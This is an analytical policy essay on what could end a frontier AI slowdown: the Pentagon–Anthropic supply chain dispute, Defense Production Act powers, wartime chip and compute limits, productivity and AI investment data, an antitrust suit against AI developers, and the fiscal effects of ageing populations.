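In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Anthropic had no general objection to military work. By Amodei's account it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation.

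Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to accept, or the government would either force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied it was essential to it. He refused. That Friday the administration apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act and chose the label, with six months for the armed forces to switch to other suppliers, according to the legal news site Lawfare. The war with Iran began within a day.

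The government issued the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it under both. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first statute as unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system, while the second covers "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent under the second (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

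The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority found that fear reasonable, while the dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

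Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposes a rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to one because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials support Anthropic, claiming that its position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's products.

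The dispute was about how the armed forces could use an existing model. Nobody asked Anthropic to build a better one or to work faster. But the legal reasoning could also apply to a slowdown. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling potentially turns a power against compromised suppliers into one against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military requirements. A company that withheld its newest model during a war might look like such a company.

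The government could punish Anthropic without losing access to AI because other companies were willing to take its place. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours before the attack on Iran. One company's slowdown is therefore unlikely to hold back an army for long, and a government doesn't need to force that company to end it. An industry-wide limit would protect each company from losing business to a less cautious one, but it would also leave the armed forces with no alternative supplier, which would give the government a much stronger reason to try to end the limit.

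### What a government can order a company to do

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use, dates from the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government routinely uses the power to put its orders first. Rozenshtein notes that the other two powers are largely untested and that the government has hardly used allocation since the 1950s.

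The Act's reach depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The government could get faster access to a released model through an ordinary priority order. Whether it could demand the same model without the company's restrictions is contestable, although the Act's broad allocation power somewhat favours the government. An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend, because the Act does not clearly let the government demand something the company does not make. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

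By the same reasoning, an order to train a new frontier model would have a weak legal basis. An order for a finished model that a company was holding back would fall somewhere in between, since the model exists but nobody can buy it. If Congress had passed a law against large training runs, a president would struggle to argue that an older and more general statute allowed him to order one. The Act therefore threatens delayed releases more than delayed training, and voluntary limits more than legal ones.

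A threat to invoke the Defense Production Act can succeed without a court ruling, because disobeying an order is a crime and a company would probably comply under protest while it sued. The government has also grown used to invoking the Act. Trump did so for munitions in June 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports, and for oil that October. The law is temporary, and Congress most recently extended it only to 11 December, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. But Congress has renewed it many times and would be very unlikely to let it lapse in a major war.

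### New models or more use of old ones

An army at war would probably gain more at first from using existing models widely than from waiting for better ones. Claude, for example, was already helping with intelligence analysis before the Iran war. Soldiers have to learn a new system, engineers have to connect it to classified data, and someone has to find out in which situations it fails. The Pentagon allowed six months just to replace one supplier's model with others of roughly the same ability. A model whose training began after the war started would need months of training before this work could begin.

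Cyber operations are the strongest exception. A model that is better at writing software is usually better at finding ways to break into it, and an attacker can use it as soon as it is ready. If Chinese hackers were shutting down power stations while an American company had such a model in storage, the demand to release it to the armed forces would be hard to resist. But an exemption for that one use would meet the need and keep the limit on training and public release.

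In a war, the armed forces would also compete with AI researchers for chips. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and training and 40 percent to run models for customers. If the armed forces need another 40 percent, only 20 percent is left for research and training, and a training run that would have taken 100 days takes 300. A government could therefore formally end a slowdown and still get less frontier progress than before the war.

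A war over Taiwan would hurt both sides' chip supplies. TSMC's plants there could stop within days if fighting or a blockade cut off their power and materials. American developers would keep their existing chips but get few new ones, and Chinese developers, who are already short of chips, would lose whatever they still obtain from abroad. Data centres are also large, fixed targets. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place large chip clusters in monitored facilities whose locations the other side would know.

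If a country could not get more chips, the pressure for a restart would remain but might shift toward research on algorithms, the main way left to improve its AI. A wartime government might keep the cap on training runs, because it had no spare computing power to exceed it, but lift the restrictions on research. Inspectors would find those restrictions the hardest to restore, because they could not take back what researchers had learned.

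### Judging the three needs

A country at war would credibly need new frontier models mainly if a finished model is waiting or the war is long. The fighting in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years, long enough to train and deploy several generations of models. In a short war, running permitted models on more computers would work as well as developing new ones. A crisis before any fighting gives a government more time to prepare, so restarting development could help more. But most crises do not end in war, nobody knows in advance which ones will, and the risk added by a restart would remain after a false alarm.

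Rivalry is a credible reason to end a long slowdown, because a state that stood still for twenty years while its rival advanced would be dangerously weak. But a verified limit on the rival's AI development would address this threat as well as a restart would, and no pandemic has a similar remedy. Whether rivalry justifies ending a slowdown therefore depends on whether the rival is really moving ahead. A government that rejects inspections has a weak case for restarting on the grounds that it does not know how far its rival has progressed.

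In a military crisis, unlike in a pandemic, Washington and Beijing would each want to restart frontier AI development while the other stayed paused. Both would feel all three needs at the same time but act on them separately, when their scientists had the least contact and their governments had the least patience for safety testing. Because a joint restart would give neither side an advantage, they would be more likely to end a treaty than to amend it.

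Forecasts of a great-power war vary widely. American intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. In an Atlantic Council survey published in early 2025, 65 percent of 357 strategists and other experts expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and 40 percent expected another world war. These percentages are shares of respondents rather than probabilities of war, and people who study conflict may overestimate its likelihood. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Clare put the chance of a great-power war at about one in three over roughly thirty years. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 1.3 percent a year, or about 3 percent during a two-year slowdown and 24 percent during a twenty-year one.

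A crisis can end a slowdown even if it doesn't lead to war, and crises are more common than wars. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 during the Berlin crisis, though the great powers were not at war. The chance that military fear ends a twenty-year halt is therefore probably higher than the chance of a war in that time. For a slowdown of a year or two, standing rivalry is a greater danger than a crisis or war, because it exists from the start and a president can act on it without an emergency.

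## Weak productivity growth and economies that lean on AI investment

Politicians could want to end an AI slowdown for two economic reasons. Productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work, has grown slowly in most rich countries for about twenty years, and many hope that AI will make it grow faster. Spending on AI has also become so large that limiting the technology could cause a slump, if companies cancelled data centres and share prices fell. Productivity growth was already slow and would probably stay slow during an AI slowdown, whereas a slump could begin within weeks of the limit taking effect.

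### How slowly productivity is growing

Productivity growth has roughly halved since the early 2000s in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD (2026) estimates that if the trend before 2007 had continued, people would have produced 10 to 20 percent more per hour in 2024 than they did. In the median member country, productivity grew by 0.4 percent that year, compared with 1.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2007.

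| Economy | Latest growth in output per hour | Earlier growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 2.2% a year since late 2019, 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 1.3% a year from 1997 to 2024 |
| Euro area | 0.6% (year to first quarter of 2026) | 2.0% in total since early 2019 |
| Japan | About 1.3% (2025, early estimate) | −1.3% in 2024 |

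The American figures are official data for businesses outside farming, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but workers have received only part of the gain. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation in the latest year, and labour's share of output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. A promise that faster AI development will raise productivity may not appeal to people who doubt they will share in the gains.

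The latest British productivity figure, from the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026), looks surprisingly strong. Part of the improvement in the long-run figures comes from a new way of counting hours, which raised average growth since 1997 from 1.1 to 1.3 percent a year, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). The yearly rate also fluctuates a lot, falling from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6 percent in the fourth, according to *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026).

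The euro area has the clearest problem. Its productivity has grown by about 0.3 percent a year since 2019, based on figures from The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) that exclude distortions caused by multinational companies in Ireland. The European Central Bank expects growth of 0.4 percent in 2026 and 0.9 percent in each of the next two years, according to 24 Chasa's *Прогнозират исторически спад на безработицата в еврозоната* (2026). Japan's productivity fell in 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). The Japan Productivity Center calculated a smaller fall, of 0.6 percent, and ranked the country 28th of the 38 OECD members, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Labor Productivity Falls to 28th among OECD Countries* (2025).

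Of these four economies, the United States has by far the most power over how fast frontier AI advances, but its case for needing AI for economic growth is one of the weaker ones.

### How economists estimate what AI will add

Many forecasts start from tasks. Economists estimate what share of an economy's work AI could help with, what share of that work companies will use it for, and how much it will lower the cost. They then multiply the three numbers.

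Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a well-known low estimate this way in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In his calculation, AI could help with about 20 percent of American work, and companies would find it profitable for about 23 percent of that within ten years. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up only about half the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the three gives

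0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain in efficiency of about 0.66 percent over a decade. Companies would also invest more per worker, which makes the gain in output per hour somewhat larger. The OECD puts Acemoglu's prediction at roughly 0.12 percentage points a year.

OECD researchers expect AI to add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the G7 countries. In 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund expected a total gain of about 1 percent over five years in Europe, or 0.2 points a year. Anthropic, which sells AI models, estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year in the United States if everyone adopted them within ten years. In January 2026 it published a lower estimate of about one point, after allowing for tasks that its models fail at.

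The top of the OECD's range, an extra 1.3 points a year, is about eleven times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.12. Much smaller disagreements about the inputs could produce this gap, since raising all three by a factor of 2.2 is enough. At the higher rate, AI would make up a 10 percent shortfall in about eight years, while at the lower rate it would take more than eighty.

The OECD cites a 2026 study of 12,000 firms in the European Union, which found that adopting AI raised a firm's productivity by 4 percent in the short run. Other economists have found faster growth in industries that use AI more, though this pattern is not yet broad in the United States. The gains may also take time to appear in national statistics, because companies first spend money on training and reorganisation. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, which economists call a J-curve.

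Task-based estimates mostly leave out AI that invents new products or speeds up research across the economy. If AI could do nearly all the work of scientists and engineers, growth might rise far above these forecasts. Enthusiasts for rapid AI progress generally have this possibility in mind, and Acemoglu's calculation doesn't refute it, because it covers only the cost of existing work over ten years.

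### More code, but not as much more software

Software is the best place to look for large productivity gains from AI, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads, which indicate how much of that software people wanted, did not rise to match.

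A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes a share *c* of the work behind each release, and AI makes only that part *k* times as fast. Releases then become

1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*k*)

times as frequent. A rise of 180 percent means that *k* is 2.8. For releases to rise by 30 percent, *c* must be about 36 percent. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would then rise by only about 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and review it. The 180 percent is the largest effect in the study rather than an average, so the result is only a rough guide.

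Large companies show a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. AI may still be useful to firms that report no effect, since competition can force them to pass savings on to customers, and some have only just started. Even so, a government would struggle to argue that companies have already gained all they can from existing models.

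### Whether growth depends on newer models

In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, argues that a slower frontier would not slow adoption because most business customers "aren’t even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, says developers have an economic reason to advance only as fast as the market can absorb new models. The article also cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which the top 1 percent of businesses account for the vast majority of spending on AI models. Most firms could therefore use much more AI, although the heaviest users may benefit most from better models.

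By Acemoglu's numbers, costs would fall by another 1.6 percent if companies used existing AI for 80 percent of suitable work instead of 23 percent. If new models instead raised the share of work suitable for AI from 20 to 30 percent, but companies still used AI for 23 percent of it, costs would fall by only another 0.33 percent. The same models would cut costs by another 1.15 percent if companies were already using AI for 80 percent of suitable work.

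A limit on new models therefore does little economic harm while most firms are still learning to use existing ones, but the harm grows as adoption spreads. A slowdown could even speed up adoption at first. A company that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to delay rebuilding its business around the current one, but not if the next model is years away.

The case for newer models is that each generation makes new tasks possible. A company that adopted GPT-4 in 2023 got a chatbot that could draft text and short pieces of code, and no amount of staff training would have turned it into an agent that could work on a software project for hours. If the remaining 64 percent of the work behind a software release needs better judgment than current models have, wider use of those models will not remove the bottleneck. Frontier progress may also increase adoption, because newer models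 can be more reliable, which may persuade cautious firms to start using AI.

Earlier technologies give some support to both arguments. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors. The motors were good enough long before then, but factories had to redesign their buildings and routines. Computers also took years to show up in productivity figures, but chips became far faster and cheaper in the meantime. The computers of 1970 could not have produced the gains of the late 1990s, however widely firms had used them. A two-year slowdown resembles the wait for factories to reorganise, whereas a twenty-year halt would be more like freezing computers at their 1970 level.

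A short slowdown would sacrifice only modest growth. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth and new models account for half of that. A two-year halt would then leave output about 1 percent lower. If the gap lasted ten years, people would lose about a tenth of one year's consumption, and by the earlier calculation, avoiding that loss would justify an added extinction risk of only about 0.04 percent. The explosive growth that might justify much more risk would come from AI that could do most research on its own. Supporters of a slowdown fear that same AI, so the risk would rise along with the gain.

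### What happens to growth if AI investment stops

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to a count made after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The total is a little over 2 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP), though some of the money goes to warehouses or to data centres abroad.

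Economists disagree about how much AI investment has contributed to American growth. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025 as a whole. Much of the difference comes from imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase to investment and then subtract it as an import, and it raises Taiwan's GDP rather than America's.

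Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the growth. His percentage therefore also does not mean that growth would have nearly vanished without AI.

Growth depends on the change in investment rather than its level. If American GDP is about $32 trillion and companies spend the whole $725 billion in the United States, the rise from $410 billion adds about one percentage point to growth, before adjusting for inflation. The effect on the next year's growth depends on whether spending rises again.

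| AI investment in the following year | Effect on growth if nothing is imported | Effect if 60% is imported |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by another $315 billion | +1.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Stays at $725 billion | None | None |
| Falls by half | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |

A slowdown could therefore remove the boost just by stopping investment from rising. Halving investment would hurt the economy, but with American growth of around 2 percent, it would not cause a recession by itself. Builders and chip workers who lost their jobs would also spend less, making the effect larger than the table shows.

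How far investment would fall depends on the kind of limit. Data centres train new models but also run finished ones for customers, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would barely affect that second business. Mikhailov points out that developers earn more by selling their existing models than by spending billions on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, would leave companies little reason to keep building data centres for ever-larger models.

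A sudden stop would affect other countries too. Taiwan and South Korea sell many of the chips. In Britain, computer programming and consultancy has contributed most to growth in 2026, and many of the firms with the biggest rises in turnover work in AI and cloud computing, according to ABC Money's *UK economy grows 0.2% in September as August is revised to zero* (2026). The Office for National Statistics says it is hard to measure how much of the increase comes from AI. The European Central Bank expects the euro area to benefit less from the AI boom than some Asian economies, so the euro area would also lose less from a stop.

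### Share prices and pensions

A fall in share prices would probably do more damage than the fall in investment. By late 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their shares halved in value and no others changed, the index would fall by about 17 percent. Someone with 60 percent of their pension in a fund that tracks the index would lose about a tenth of the pension, even if they had never chosen to invest in AI.

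In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market crash as large as the dot-com crash of 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Households would feel poorer and spend less, and she expected American growth to fall by about two percentage points. The dot-com crash was very severe, taking nearly 80 percent off the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, but the recession that followed in 2001 was short and fairly mild.

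Share prices reflect expectations, so they could fall as soon as a binding limit looked likely to pass, long before it delayed any model. They could also recover on news that a government planned to lift it. A president could see the apparent benefit of a restart within hours, while a restart during a pandemic would take many months to produce a vaccine.

Investors may lose faith in AI for reasons other than a slowdown, such as the fact that most firms in McKinsey's survey have yet to profit from AI. If a crash was coming anyway, a slowdown would change its timing and give people something to blame. Restarting development would then do little for share prices, because the companies would have trouble raising money for larger training runs.

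### Companies that oppose a slowdown

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A 1 percent fall in the value of a $4 trillion company costs its shareholders $40 billion, and its executives can quickly hire lobbyists. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but few people would notice the reduction or spend much time defending it. Chip makers, construction firms, electricity suppliers and towns that depend on data-centre taxes would also have reasons to oppose a strict limit.

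So far, however, some of the loudest commercial opposition has come from companies that trail the leaders. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as supporters of some kind of slowdown. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, thinks its model is about six months behind the best and fears that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Perplexity, an American one, have made similar complaints, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves or close.

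Their objection is strong against a freeze that holds every company where it is, but weaker against a limit that applies only at the frontier, because Bellamy's institute could keep improving until it caught up with OpenAI. But prices would probably fall once several equally good models were on sale, and the leading companies might then support the limit less.

On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions worth less. They say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google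 made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also cite a July statement by senior employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*).

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. American antitrust law generally prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Rivals do not break it merely by behaving alike, so the plaintiffs will have to show that public messages of support amounted to an agreement. If they can, safety may be a poor defence. In a 1978 case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they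 could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety, while Altman said that companies did not need to wait for one. No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the company from the suit (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

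Even if the suit fails, it could weaken a slowdown. Lawyers may advise companies to avoid joint commitments, which would leave each company to act alone or wait for a law. A company that slows down alone has a commercial reason to speed up again as soon as a rival moves ahead.

### Who would press for a restart, and for how long

Weak productivity growth is a credible reason to end a twenty-year halt, but a much less credible reason to end a slowdown of one or two years, when companies could still gain more from the models they already have. After twenty years, they would probably have got most of what they could from old models. The need for growth persists, but those who feel it most can't necessarily end a slowdown. Europe and Japan have weaker growth than the United States and much less influence over the leading developers. The American public does not seem impatient either, and mostly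 doubts that AI will help the economy. Weak growth is therefore more likely to make politicians reluctant to renew a limit than to make them end one suddenly.

If the limit caused a slump, the government that could lift it would come under pressure to do so. American investors, companies and future pensioners would lose money at the same time, and a restart could plausibly raise share prices within days. Whether the need for a restart is credible depends on the alternatives. Without newer AI, a central bank can still cut interest rates and a government can still support spending. Those measures would not restore the value of a company whose shares depended on building superintelligence, but legislators could have foreseen its shareholders' losses when they passed the limit.

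China would have less economic need to end the slowdown, because its AI companies invest far less than American ones. If the United States restarted development to rescue its stock market, a treaty partner would have little reason to think the danger from AI had changed.

The pressure to end the slowdown would also fade. Share prices would fall quickly when investors learned of a limit, but after a few years most of the losses would be over, and money and workers would have moved to other industries or to permitted uses of AI. A slump caused by the slowdown is most likely to end it in the first year or two, whereas most other emergencies become more likely the longer it lasts. Legislators could soften the shock by announcing the limit well in advance and tightening it in stages. But a long notice period would also give companies time to lobby against the limit and a reason to train the largest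 models they could before it took effect.

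## Ageing populations and strained public finances

A slump caused by an AI slowdown would fade, but the cost of an ageing population keeps growing. Most rich countries pay for pensions, and for much of their health and social care, with taxes on current workers. When birth rates fall and people live longer, each worker supports more retired people. A government can raise taxes, cut benefits, make people retire later or borrow, but voters dislike the first three. Faster growth from AI looks like a way to avoid choosing among these options.

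### Fewer workers for each pensioner

| Country | Share of people aged 65 or over | Projected share |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28.6% (2020) | 38.7% (2070) |
| Italy | 24.3% (2024) | 34.6% (2050) |
| South Korea | 17.4% (2022) | 47.7% (2072) |
| China | 15.6% (2024) | About 31% (2050) |
| United States | About 17% (2022) | About 23% (2050) |

These are official national figures, except for the Chinese projection, which comes from the United Nations. The Japanese and Korean projections date from 2023 and assume higher birth rates than either country has had recently, so they may be too optimistic.

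South Korea has little public debt today, but in 2025 its finance ministry projected that this debt would rise from 49 percent of GDP to 156 percent by 2065. Italy already spends more than 15 percent of GDP on pensions. In China, a state research institute estimated in 2019 that the main pension fund for urban workers would run out by 2035, and the government began raising the retirement age in 2025.

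The United States is ageing more slowly, but from 2030 its population will grow only through immigration, according to the *Immigration* page of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. Social Security, the public pension system, has 185 million workers paying in and 71 million people drawing benefits, or 2.6 workers for each beneficiary. Social Security's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts the system's cost at 5.3 percent of GDP in 2026 and 6.9 percent at its peak in 2084.

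Social Security has paid out more than it takes in since 2021, and reserves cover the difference. The retirement fund's reserves will run out in the last quarter of 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Workers would still be paying in, but the Social Security Trustees calculate that the fund's income would then cover only 78 percent of retirement benefits, so someone due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. If Congress let the retirement fund also use the separate disability fund, the money would last until the third quarter of 2034. Medicare's fund for older people's hospital care will fall short a year after the retirement fund does, according to AP's *Social Security’s retirement trust fund faces a funding shortfall a year earlier* (2026).

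### How government debt grows

Economists measure debt as a share of GDP because a larger economy can support more of it. If *r* is the average interest rate on the debt and *g* is the growth rate of GDP, then

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) + primary deficit.

The primary deficit is government borrowing excluding interest payments, as a share of GDP. Both *r* and *g* include inflation. Suppose debt starts at 100 percent of GDP and the primary deficit is 3 percent every year.

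| Growth | Interest rate | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 130% |
| 5% | 4% | 120% |
| 5% | Rises from 4% to 5% over five years | 128% |
| 5% | 5% | 130% |

An extra percentage point of growth a year reduces the debt by 10 percent of GDP, but the gain disappears if interest rates rise by the same amount. The third row is more realistic, since a government pays the new rate only as old bonds come due. Even if interest rates stayed at 4 percent, growth would have to reach about 7.2 percent a year to keep debt at 100 percent of GDP.

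The American figures are close to those in this example. CBO (2026) expects a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP this year and 2.1 percent in 2036. It still expects the total deficit to grow from 5.8 to 6.7 percent, mostly because of interest, and debt to rise from 101 to 120 percent. Debt will reach 175 percent by 2056, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits.

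### What AI could do for budgets

CBO's forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In 2025, CBO also calculated that if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than expected, debt would reach 113 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). In another CBO scenario, interest rates rose by an extra 0.05 percentage points each year, and debt passed 200 percent of GDP.

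Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, applied CBO's method to its newer forecast. They considered several ways AI might add to growth and its gains might be distributed, and assumed Congress would not change policy in response.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
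| None beyond CBO's forecast | | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from wages and capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from wages and capital | 81% |

Only the last case leaves debt lower than it is today. Debt falls further when the gains go to the rich, because they pay higher tax rates. But if all the gains go to owners of capital, doubling the extra growth doesn't reduce debt any further, because capital income is taxed lightly.

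The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects much less. Its director, Kent Smetters, estimated that about 40 percent of the economy is exposed to AI, according to the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Knowledge at Wharton reports that the group expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Dynan and her co-authors estimate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise GDP by about 5 percent after one decade and 16 percent after three. Third Way, a think tank, concludes that AI could improve public finances slightly but is unlikely to change the course of the national debt much, because demographic and spending pressures are the debt's main causes.

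Rapid growth would do little to reduce the US federal deficit in the next few years. Economists at Yale modelled annual growth of 3.3 percent with a falling share of income going to workers. In that scenario, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has published long-term scenarios that do not estimate the effect of AI separately. David Miles, one of its senior officials, told members of Parliament that health and support for the elderly, in roughly equal parts, explain almost all of a projected rise in public spending of about 10 percent of GDP. OBR (2026) concludes that the government will probably have to act in nearly every scenario, though higher productivity growth could help. In 2024, the OBR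 projected that debt would reach about 270 percent of GDP in fifty years, but would stay below 100 percent if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster. Few forecasters expect AI to raise growth by that much, and none can be sure that such an increase would last fifty years.

The International Monetary Fund has focused on what governments should do if AI replaces workers. In a 2024 paper, its staff recommended better unemployment insurance and stronger taxes on capital income, and advised against a special tax on AI.

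### Why governments would keep only part of the gain

In the case where everyone gains, AI reduces American debt by 39 percent of GDP. Slower growth in government spending than in the economy accounts for 30 percentage points of that, and higher revenue as a share of GDP for only 2. Under present law, Americans' starting pensions rise with productivity because they depend on past wages, but after retirement their pensions rise only with prices. Pensioners would therefore fall behind workers. Spending on roads, schools and defence would also grow more slowly than the economy, at least for the first decade.

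Congress might not allow this. Over the past six decades, federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP, and neither has most spending outside pensions and health. The government also has to compete for staff. If AI raises programmers' productivity and pay, hospitals and care homes will have to pay more too, or lose workers, even if each nurse can look after no more patients than before. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a larger boost from AI than CBO does. But he does not expect politicians to leave policy alone, which the paper's estimates require.

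Another reason for caution is that AI could reduce tax revenue by shifting income from wages to profits. Dynan and colleagues assume that the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent in federal tax on ordinary income but only about 15 percent on the extra capital income from AI. On those assumptions, the government would lose about $11 for every $100 that AI moved from their wages to their profits. Social Security would be affected more, because it is funded mainly by a tax on wages. A company that replaced its accounts department with AI agents could make larger profits while paying less into Social Security.

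The displaced accountants might also need unemployment benefits, training or public health insurance. In the paper's most disruptive case, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher after thirty years, and the share of adults working or looking for work is 4 points lower. The debt figures do not include new programmes for displaced workers.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution study by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, worth $2.2 trillion in 2036, according to Fortune (2026). But people would live longer and draw pensions for longer, displaced workers would need support, income would shift to capital, interest rates would rise, and an AI arms race could increase defence spending. These effects would cancel between half and two-thirds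 of the improvement, as Pringle (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*. The remaining gain, roughly 1.6 to 2.4 percent of GDP a year, would still be large, but it would require an exceptional boom.

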